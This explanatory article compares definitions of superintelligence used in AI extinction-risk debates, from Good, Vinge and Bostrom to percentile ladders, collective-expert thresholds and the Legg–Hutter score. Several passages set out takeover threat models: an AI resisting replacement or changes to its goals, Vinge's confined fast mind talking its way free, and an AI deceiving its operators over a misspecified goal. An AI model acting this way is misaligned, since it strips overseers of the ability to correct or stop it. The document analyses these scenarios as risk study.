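# What "superintelligence" means in debates about AI extinction risk: thresholds relative to people and absolute thresholds

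## The extinction argument and the threshold it needs

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose ability is well beyond that of humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Writers on the long-term risks of AI use the word mainly when arguing that a superintelligence could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the world from people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, means AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the two as separate stages with a gap of uncertain length between them. In the expert surveys he reports, the pooled estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance that it would arrive within thirty.

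The worry is older than the word "superintelligence". Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine good enough to design a still better one, which would lead to an "explosion" of progress. He wrote that the result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

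People who make this argument today usually say that the danger comes with superintelligence, but they disagree about where superintelligence begins. Some measure it against a single person, some against humanity combined, and some on a scale defined without reference to people. Others deny that there is a line at all. Two people can therefore agree that superintelligence would probably kill everyone but have quite different machines in mind.

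### The argument in steps

The argument comes in many versions, and most of them share a skeleton of four steps:

1. An AI passes some level of ability.
2. Its goals differ from human goals.
3. It can defeat any attempt to stop it.
4. Humanity dies out, or loses control of its future for good.

Bostrom summarizes the argument in his preface. People dominate the planet because of a modest advantage in general intelligence over other animals, which compounded as each generation built on the work of the last. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on the machines in the same way. Unlike the gorillas, people have the advantage of building the machines. But he expects controlling a superintelligence to be hard, and he expects people to get only one chance, since a superintelligence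 with unfriendly goals would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals.

The second step does not require the AI to hate anyone. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an indifferent AI would be dangerous because "human survival requires scarce resources" and the AI may have other uses for them. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence would not by itself bring an AI's goals closer to human ones. This step does not depend on how capable the AI is, since even a very limited program can pursue something its makers never intended. With a program that limited, the makers then find the fault and repair it.

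The third step turns a fault into a catastrophe. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defends it with a thought experiment about confinement. You are locked in your house with limited data access to the outside, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge argues that over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. At that ratio, ten years of your planning would take about five minutes of your masters' time. He concludes that physical confinement is impractical. He also finds built-in rules inadequate, because he thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition between people would favour the rivals.

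The word "superintelligence" usually appears in the first step, which says only that an AI reaches some level of ability, but it is there to support the third. For that, the level must be high enough that nobody can stop the AI. This is the danger threshold, the level of ability at which an AI could cause human extinction or take control from humanity. To call superintelligence dangerous is to claim that any AI that meets the definition is at or above this threshold. If a writer defines the word so broadly that it covers a tireless, well-read office assistant, the claim needs a great deal of support. If he defines it as the power to defeat all of humanity, the claim is trivially true, and the hard question becomes whether anyone will ever build such an AI.

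### The founding definitions

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" rather than "superintelligence". He defined it, in a passage Vinge quotes at length, as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He chose this threshold because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses every person in all such activities can design better machines than people can, and those machines can design better ones again. In the first step of the extinction argument, this "intelligence explosion" helps explain how AI could rise far above the human level. The comparison with people matters here because human engineers build the first such machine, and it has to be better than they are at designing machines to start the explosion.

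The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is odd given that Good had mentioned extermination six years before. On the whole the paper is not a warning, and it raises the risk in a proviso. It says that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

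Vinge thought that Good had seen the runaway but had not followed it to its worst consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His threshold is looser than Good's, since he writes of "entities with greater than human intelligence" without saying which humans he means or how much greater the intelligence must be. He describes four ways such entities could arise: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. People remain part of the superhuman entity in all but the first. He considers physical extinction one possible outcome, but suspects it may not be the most frightening.

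By the end of the decade the definition had become more precise. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. He leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but he excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can. He argues that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

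Sixteen years later Bostrom gave the definition that later writers quote most, though he called it tentative. It says that a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. This definition no longer mentions the best brains, but thirty pages later he writes that a superintelligence must greatly outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". He concedes that this is still quite vague and distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system.

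Bostrom ruled out groups in 1998, but his collective form of superintelligence includes them if they are good enough. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with present-day technology and a million times the real Earth's population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 such people alive at once. Bostrom counts its civilisation as a loosely integrated superintelligence, although no single mind there is better than a human one.

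Good, Vinge and Bostrom each set what one may call a human-relative threshold, a level of ability defined by comparison with people. None of them names a test that a machine could take or a piece of work that it would have to complete. Later definitions in this family change the comparison but still measure machines against people.

### Four choices in any comparison with people

A threshold relative to people needs a comparison group, which may be a median adult, the best expert, a large organisation or humanity combined. Good's phrase "any man however clever" sets the standard by individuals. This is more demanding than it looks, because the machine has to surpass the best chess player at chess and the best chemist at chemistry, and no actual person is both. It is still much less demanding than surpassing everyone together. A machine might prove theorems better than any living mathematician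 and still produce less mathematics in a year than the whole profession does. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in their comparison group. His speed superintelligence has to do what a single human intellect can do, but much faster. His collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing system, and he is willing to count firms, countries and even humankind as a whole as such systems. He nevertheless argues that the three forms are equivalent in a practically relevant sense.

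A threshold relative to people also depends on which tools those people may use. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a human with a PhD and a good computer workstation, even one without a network connection, could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He also proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of one human and one program, to find out whether the pair could beat either alone. A chemist with a library, a laboratory and good software is a stronger opponent than the same chemist with a pencil. If the comparison group keeps its tools, including last year's AI, the threshold rises as the tools improve, and a machine that would have passed it in one year may fall short of it in the next. The founding definitions don't specify which tools are allowed. Bostrom's phrase "the best human brains", taken literally, would exclude the workstation, but it is doubtful that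 he chose it for that reason.

The definitions are most obviously vague about how far a superintelligence must exceed people. Good writes "far", Vinge "greater", and Bostrom "much" in one place and "greatly" in another. For speed alone, Bostrom suggests something like several orders of magnitude and trusts the reader to interpret that sensibly. That leaves a wide range, since his examples of speed superintelligence differ by a factor of a hundred. A mind running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day.

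Margins in quality are harder still to specify, because nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range. Bostrom defines quality superintelligence by comparison with animals, as intelligence at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Vinge doubts that speed could ever make up such a distance. He calls a human-like mind that is merely faster "weakly superhuman", and asks whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, could arrive at a single human insight. If it could not, speed and quality are different kinds of margin, and "far beyond human" has at least two meanings, apart from the question of how far.

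The definitions also differ in how many domains a superintelligence must excel in. Good requires all intellectual activities. Bostrom required practically every field in 1998, and in 2014 he required virtually all domains of interest on one page and "many very general" domains on another. These requirements exclude anything that outperforms people only in a narrow area. Bats interpret sonar better than people, calculators do arithmetic better, and the chess program Deep Fritz plays better chess, but Bostrom denies that Deep Fritz is a superintelligence because it is clever only within chess. He uses restricted labels for narrower superiority, such as "engineering superintelligence" for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best current minds in engineering and perhaps nowhere else.

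The founding definitions are hard to apply to an AI with jagged ability, meaning one that is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Suppose an AI writes software and finds security flaws better than any person alive, but loses track of a simple errand that a ten-year-old could run. The definitions don't specify how many such failures it may have and still count as superhuman in virtually all domains, so different readers will draw the line in different places. The extinction argument doesn't depend on breadth as such. Its third step requires whichever abilities would decide an attempt to stop the AI. Unbeatable chess is not enough, since the owner of Deep Fritz can switch it off in the middle of a game. But an AI whose strengths included the decisive abilities could pass the danger threshold without meeting any of these definitions. An AI could also meet most of the definitions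 and remain below the threshold if it was superhuman at nearly everything except those abilities.

### The scale and the danger threshold

The case of jagged ability shows the difference between two questions that much of the debate confuses. The first is whether to measure ability by comparison with people or on a scale that makes no reference to them. The second is what sets the danger threshold, meaning why a given level of ability would be enough for extinction or the loss of control. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Even if "superintelligence" means "far better than people", the danger need not come from being far better than people.

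Suppose that an AI could kill everyone once it had designed a certain machine, and that it has one year to finish the design. The best engineer of 2014, working alone, would need ten thousand years. The danger threshold is then ten thousand times that engineer's working speed. This threshold is expressed relative to a person, but it is fixed, because the engineer of 2014 serves only as a unit of measurement, like the horse in horsepower. If better training makes the best engineer of 2040 twice as fast, the same threshold becomes five thousand times the speed of the 2040 engineer, and the ability the AI needs is unchanged.

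Bostrom specifies that the threshold for collective superintelligence refers to the performance levels of the early twenty-first century. The date keeps the threshold fixed, whereas an undated one such as "better than the best human minds" rises as the best human minds improve. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and he notes that on this basis alone the collective intelligence of present-day humanity might count as approaching superintelligence by a Pleistocene standard.

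An absolute threshold is a level of ability defined without comparison to people. It may be the ability to complete a stated task, or a score on a universal measure such as the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical average of performance over all computable tasks that gives simpler tasks more weight. An absolute measure does not settle what makes an AI dangerous either. Someone could grade every AI and every group of people by Legg–Hutter score and still hold that an AI becomes dangerous only when its score exceeds its opponents' by some margin. The danger threshold would then rise whenever the opponents improved, even though the scale is defined without reference to them.

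A warning about AI "smarter than all of humanity" is therefore ambiguous on its own. The phrase may describe how much ability an AI would need to be dangerous, using humanity as a convenient unit. Or it may mean that the AI would be dangerous because it outmatched humanity, in which case the same AI would not pose that threat to a more capable humanity.

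## Thresholds set by comparison with people

An AI can be compared with anyone from a typical adult to humanity combined, and which comparison a writer uses to define superintelligence depends a good deal on the writer's purpose. Someone tracking technical progress wants many closely spaced thresholds, so that every new system can be placed among them, while someone warning about extinction wants a single threshold, high enough that people could not defeat an AI that had reached it.

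### From the typical adult to the best expert

The lowest threshold is usually called AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues choose median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AI to meet this standard will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the long AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that there is no such thing as "human level" because people differ so much in any one kind of mental work. It therefore sets separate thresholds for AI that performs like an average person and AI that performs like an expert.

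Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, grades performance one domain at a time. An "infrahuman" AI does worse than most people. A "par-human" AI does about as well as most people, better in some places and worse in others. A "weakly superhuman" AI beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time, and a "strongly superhuman" AI is better than everyone by a significant margin. "Optimal" means nothing could do better. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Without the "optimal" option, no machine could qualify, because none can be strongly superhuman at simple games such as tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw.

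Arbital also expects a superintelligence to be "efficient" relative to every person and every group of people, which means that none of them can predict a mistake in its estimates or plans. For example, a superintelligence may misestimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a person cannot predict that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the AI knows that too. The same holds for plans. Suppose people predict that an AI trying to maximize some quantity will follow plan A. If someone then finds a plan B that would give the AI more of that quantity on average, the AI probably won't follow A. It may not follow B either, because there may be an even better plan C that nobody has thought of.

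Chess programs could reliably beat people about ten years before human help stopped improving their play. By 2006 the best programs reliably beat human masters, but a human and a program together could still do better than a program alone, a possibility Vinge had wanted to explore through tournaments. These mixed teams began to lose to programs playing alone only around 2016.

Arbital defines superintelligence strictly but does not treat it as the danger threshold. It expects most of the problems of giving an AI safe goals to appear before superintelligence, which it considers usually sufficient for such a problem but rarely necessary. On this view, the term is useful for reasoning about the hardest case but is a poor guide to when these problems begin.

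*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the adjectives with percentiles. It ranks systems by performance and separately classifies them as "narrow" or "general". The examples below come from the paper and date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
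| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none (this cell is ASI) |

From level 2 to level 4, the comparison group is adults who already have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels more demanding than a comparison with the whole population would, but level 4 is still well below level 5. If a million people practise a skill, ten thousand of them are better than someone at the 99th percentile, and a level 5 system has to outperform all of them.

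Morris and colleagues require only that the system outperform 100% of humans, by however small a margin, whereas Bostrom wrote "greatly exceeds". Morris and colleagues also count tasks that no person can perform, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, since a machine that could do one of these would by definition outperform everyone at it.

They built the ladder mainly so that researchers and regulators could compare models in the same terms, much as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation. They also think that worries about extinction are most likely to become real at the "Exceptional" and "ASI" levels, because an AI more able than its operators across many kinds of work might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. But an AI's operators are a small group, and few of them are the best in the world at anything, so an AI could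 outperform all of them and still be worse than the leading specialist in every field. This reason therefore supports a threshold somewhat below ASI, which is perhaps why the range begins at "Exceptional" (level 4). Morris and colleagues also think that risk depends on how much autonomy people give a system, and point out that the owner of a very capable AI may choose to use it only as a tool.

The ladder is less precise about breadth than about performance. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master, although they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to dividing generality into only two categories and propose five levels instead. The objection matters most at the top level. If one AI beat every human at 70% of cognitive tasks and another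 did so at 97%, both would be at level 5 for performance on those tasks, and the ladder would give little guidance on whether either is a superintelligence.

Writers also give different names to the same level of ability. Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts. It asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of, combined into one person who speaks a hundred languages and never tires. No actual human has such abilities. Morris and colleagues would call a machine slightly better than the best specialist in every field a superintelligence, while Keep the Future Human would still call it AGI.

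### How far above the best

A percentile scale stops at 100, so it cannot distinguish an AI that barely beats the best human from one that beats them by a wide margin. The AI Futures Project needs a threshold whose arrival it can forecast, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) specifies a margin. It defines an ASI as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at nearly every cognitive task, is "2x greater" than the lead those humans have over the median professional. A footnote gives the formula, which shows that "2x greater" means twice as large, not three times.

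If the median professional scores 100 at some task and the best human scores 200, the gap between them is 100 and the threshold is 200 + 2 × 100 = 400, which is coincidentally twice the best human's score. If the best human scored only 120, the gap would be 20 and the threshold would be 120 + 2 × 20 = 160, less than twice the best score (240). The required lead over the best human is therefore smaller in fields where people differ little from one another.

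Most skills, such as a scientist's judgement about which experiment to run next, do not come with scores like these, so AI Futures Project measures the gaps in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. It imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the relevant population, as if from parallel Earths, and finds the share of them whom the AI would outperform. It then converts that share into a distance from the median on a bell curve.

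The resulting thresholds are extremely high. Suppose that the best researcher in some group is 3 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. The threshold is then 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 standard deviations, a level that about one person in nine quintillion (9 × 10¹⁸) reaches. Nine quintillion is tens of millions of times the number of people who have ever lived. The threshold can be calculated exactly, but there is no person at that level whose work an evaluator could examine. To judge whether an AI has reached it, the evaluator would have to extrapolate a long way from the difference between a good researcher and a great one.

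AI Futures Project also defines the "median professional" hypothetically, as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had professional training in the task. This is because in professions that select their members strictly, the actual median member may be nearly as good as the best. If the actual median in such a field scored 180 and the best 200, the threshold would be only 240, and it would be easier for an AI to count as superintelligent in the fields with the most capable people. With a hypothetical median of 100, the threshold in that field would go back up to 400.

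Under the definition's test, the AI is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States at the required level. A lower milestone, the "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", has to automate the same share of jobs but only as well as the top experts. This milestone is close to what Morris and colleagues call ASI, so people using the two schemes could date the arrival of superintelligence differently even if they agreed about what every machine could do. The gap between their dates would depend on how quickly AI advances from the lower milestone to the project's ASI. In the project's simulations, the time from full automation of AI research to ASI ranges from a few months to much longer, and in some runs progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

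A third way to state the margin is statistical. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares an AI with groups of experts on several families of tasks. For each family, it divides the AI's average lead by the standard error, which measures how far chance alone could move that average. It suggests a cut-off of 2, roughly the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. To count as superintelligent, the AI must reach this cut-off in every family, and its ability to improve itself must be growing.

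A statistically significant lead can be small. Suppose that the AI leads by 1 point on average and that the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 10 ÷ √100 = 1, the ratio is 1, and the AI fails. With 400 tasks of the same kind, the standard error falls to 0.5, the ratio rises to 2, and the same AI passes, although its average lead is still 1 point. Such a test can show that an AI is better than a group of experts, but applying the word "far" in Good's definition requires a measure of size, such as the one AI Futures Project proposes.

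### Humanity combined

Some writers think that the best individual is the wrong comparison. One reason is that an AI can run as many copies at once. Genewein and colleagues note that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances that interact with the world in parallel. They compare ASI with large groups of people from the outset, to avoid having to decide where one AI ends and a group of AIs begins. Another reason comes from the extinction argument, in which an AI that tried to take control of the world would face governments and armies rather than one clever person.

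Keep the Future Human uses "superintelligence" only for AI that outperforms collective human expertise. The minimum it describes is many AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. It suggests that dealing with such a system would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation than talking to another mind.

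Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the individual and the collective comparison side by side. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. They describe the AI that worries them as smarter than any living human and smarter than humanity collectively. But they apply the label "artificial superintelligence" once an AI exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which is a comparison with people one at a time, so an AI could earn the name while humanity as a whole was still the more capable of the two. The gap hardly matters if such an AI soon improves itself past the higher line. If improvement is slow, it could last for years, and the title would then be a much stronger claim about the AI at the start of that period than about the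 AI at the end. (The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of 2025, has a similar ambiguity, since to outperform "all humans" may mean each of them or all of them together.)

Raemon, who writes about AI risk under that name, responded to this ambiguity by coining the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that is overwhelmingly more capable than humanity as a whole. He thinks such an AI would probably kill everyone unless its makers got its goals almost exactly right, partly because it could out-plan humanity and partly because it would carry any small mismatch between its aims and human ones to an extreme. He considers an AI somewhat smarter than any single person less threatening in itself, but he worries about people running many of them and giving them freedom to act.

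He leaves the plain word "superintelligence" to these weaker systems because he thinks people will use it for them anyway. Most of the AIs that people want to discuss at present are fairly general and superhuman in some respects, and speakers will stretch a short, attractive word to cover them. Anyone using the word in its strict sense would then have to explain it again in every conversation, so he prefers to give the strict meaning a clumsy name that nobody will want to use for anything else.

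Some people object that Raemon gives up too easily, because the established definitions already required an AI to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, and nobody called Deep Blue or a pocket calculator a superintelligence. Others dispute whether "overwhelming" describes the AI or the world it faces. The first objection is right about past usage, since Bostrom's definition does exclude Deep Blue. But Raemon is predicting how people will talk, and a definition in a 2014 book does little to change that. People already use the word for machines as different as the level 5 systems of Morris and colleagues and the more advanced civilisation of *Keep the Future Human*.

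Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used both comparisons in a speech at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* reports his prediction that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside. CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he also said future systems could outperform human chief executives and leading scientists. AI could reach either milestone without the other. Ten billion copies of an AI with the ability of a median adult would have more total capacity than humanity, but none of them could replace a leading scientist. A single AI that outperformed every chief executive and scientist would have only a tiny share of the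 world's total capacity.

Genewein and colleagues set the most detailed threshold based on groups of people. Their ASI exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. At a minimum, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". They compare the size of the group to that of a whole specialized research field or a large corporation.

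A group of 20,000 experts working for ten years puts in 200,000 person-years of work, or 5,000 research careers of forty years each. The AI has about a year to do better. It must also be able to do this for virtually any problem, though presumably not for all of them at once.

Person-years are a misleading unit for work that people cannot divide among themselves. Twenty thousand poets will not write a better sonnet together than the best of them would alone. Genewein and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they define a "collective" as the best that a large group could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. So the AI has to outperform one excellent poet with ten years to write a sonnet, but a whole organisation when the task is to build a particle accelerator.

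Well-coordinated experts are also a higher standard than real experts usually meet, because real researchers duplicate work, keep secrets and argue about credit. An AI could therefore fall short of the hypothetical group and still do better than any research field that has ever existed. Similarly, "smarter than humanity" is a much stricter threshold if it refers to everything eight billion people could do with perfect cooperation than if it refers to what they would actually manage.

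On the other hand, an AI might meet this threshold without any thought beyond a human expert's. If an AI were exactly as able as a good human expert and ten times as fast, 20,000 copies that coordinated as well as the people do would complete 200,000 person-years of work in one year and match the group. Somewhat more copies would beat it. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between their AGI and their ASI. For work that divides well, more hardware might therefore move an AI from that middle category to ASI without making it cleverer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a project that could run only one such expert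 at human speed could run 200,000 times as much after a little over five years, if it used all the growth for copies and speed. The extra copies might not help much with work that depends on a single deep insight.

Altman has also used a factor of ten, but he applied it to the world's progress rather than to a machine. Windows Central reports that he said superintelligence would seem to him to have arrived if the world began to make ten years' worth of scientific and technological progress every year. This threshold is much harder to reach than it sounds, because progress includes steps that no intelligence can speed up, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. An AI could meet the bar set by Genewein and colleagues by designing the drug in a tenth of the time, and medicine as a whole might still speed up by a much smaller factor.

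### A bar that moves with people's tools

Genewein and colleagues call any threshold relative to human performance a moving target, because better technology and education make people more capable. In 2010, a biologist usually needed months of laboratory work to find a protein's shape. With AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, she can get a good prediction in minutes. AlphaFold is superhuman at this task compared with a biologist working without it, but another AI would have to beat AlphaFold to be superhuman compared with a biologist who can use it. Once she can use that AI too, the next one will have to beat both.

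If superintelligence means outperforming people, and those people can use the machine itself, then superintelligence is impossible by definition. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in principle reach ASI level at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person using modern driver assistance, because that person would otherwise be driving. This comparison suits a regulator deciding whether to license the car now, but it doesn't give a fixed threshold, because driver assistance will keep improving.

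Genewein and colleagues instead limit the experts to the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010, including its textbooks, much as Bostrom set a fixed date for collective superintelligence. The limits on the group's size and time are meant to keep the experts from building an ASI first. Genewein and colleagues judge that tens of thousands of people starting from 2010 could not build one in ten years. History gives this judgment some support, since actual AI researchers did not build an ASI between 2010 and 2020, even with chips that improved throughout.

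A threshold tied to 2010 is hard to test because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts, take away every tool and idea from after 2010, and wait a decade for the result. Evaluators would have to estimate how the group would have done, which will get harder as fewer people remember working with 2010 technology. The threshold will also fall further behind what people can do. An AI that meets it in 2040 might be no better than an ordinary company using that year's software. AI Futures Project's test, in which the AI arrives in "the present day", uses a later date but will become outdated in the same way unless the project keeps revising it.

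Genewein and colleagues consider a second solution, which needs no date. It defines ASI as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans, who may use every available tool, including the AI itself. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition. Chess programs met this standard about ten years after they began to beat every human, so it is stricter than a standard that only requires winning. Genewein and colleagues expect it to be stricter in general, and possibly much stricter if people can use AI to extend their own abilities far into the range of superintelligence.

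They nevertheless reject it because it invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could no longer contribute any mental work to what a powerful ASI does, somebody would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile, and in that sense humans would be far from obsolete. This is more a reason to change the name than to drop the definition, which would work equally well under a plainer name. Jagged ability is a more serious difficulty. An AI might outdo every research field on Earth at nearly everything and still fail the definition because it would benefit from a human colleague who noticed one kind of blunder that it kept making.

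Altman's definitions also differ on whether the people in the comparison have help from AI. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AI that made scientific discoveries "humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like something one could properly call superintelligence. This definition compares AI with people working without it. Later that year he offered another possible definition, which The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* gives as a system that can do a better job of being President. As people usually repeat this definition, the system has to do better than any person could, even a person with help from AI.

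How much that addition raises the threshold depends on which AI the person has. If the President works with last year's model, the new system only has to beat her and that older model together. If the new system itself advises her, it must do better alone than with her input, or at least no worse, as chess programs now do without a grandmaster's suggestions. The definition then comes close to requiring that humans be obsolete in that one job. It is hard to see how anyone could check this, because a country has one President at a time and voters disagree about what makes a good one.

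By late 2026 Altman was treating a moving threshold as useful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, and to have safeguards in place before each step up. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits would apply to how smart an AI can get "relative to people", and reports that they could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. He argues that AI vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. If that is the worry, it would be wrong to keep measuring AI against people's abilities in 2010, because people who understand more could safely work with more capable machines.

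NDTV Profit reports, however, that OpenAI favours setting these limits by perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, without comparing the model with people. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To turn it into a limit relative to people, someone would have to establish which perplexity corresponds to which lead over human ability, and revise the figure whenever people, with or without AI, became more capable.

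## Measuring intelligence without reference to people

Perplexity measures only how well a program predicts text. Some theorists want a scale that covers every kind of task and on which people are one point among others. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known proposal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They considered how much a program can compress English text, a measure closely related to perplexity. The best programs at the time needed about 1.5 bits per character, and people needed about 1. But it was unclear whether a program that compressed text very well would make a good general-purpose AI.

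Legg and Hutter also rejected IQ as a measure for machines. IQ was originally a ratio, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern versions place people on a bell curve with an average of 100. Both give a person's standing within a group. This would work badly for machines, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole group would improve with the technology. A program with an average score this year could be far below average in three years without any change to its code, whereas its score on an absolute scale would stay the same. IQ tests also rely on the test-taker having abilities beyond answering IQ questions. A program with separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless for anything else.

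### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then express each part of that definition mathematically. The agent is whatever makes the choices, which may be a program or a person pressing keys. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. Each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward.

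In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time, whereas "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change her guess. The tester uses rewards instead of instructions, as people do when they train animals, because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands language. The agent has to learn for itself which actions are rewarded.

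The "wide range" is every computable environment, meaning any that a computer could in principle simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Equal weights would not be useful anyway, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that under them no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Some critics cite these theorems as proof that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their score does not use.

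Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but it gives 58 for the fifth. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter want their score to reward this preference, so they give simpler environments more weight.

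They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Complexity is not the same as difficulty, since an intricate world that paid the full reward whatever the agent did would be complex but very easy. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The score is then:

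Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

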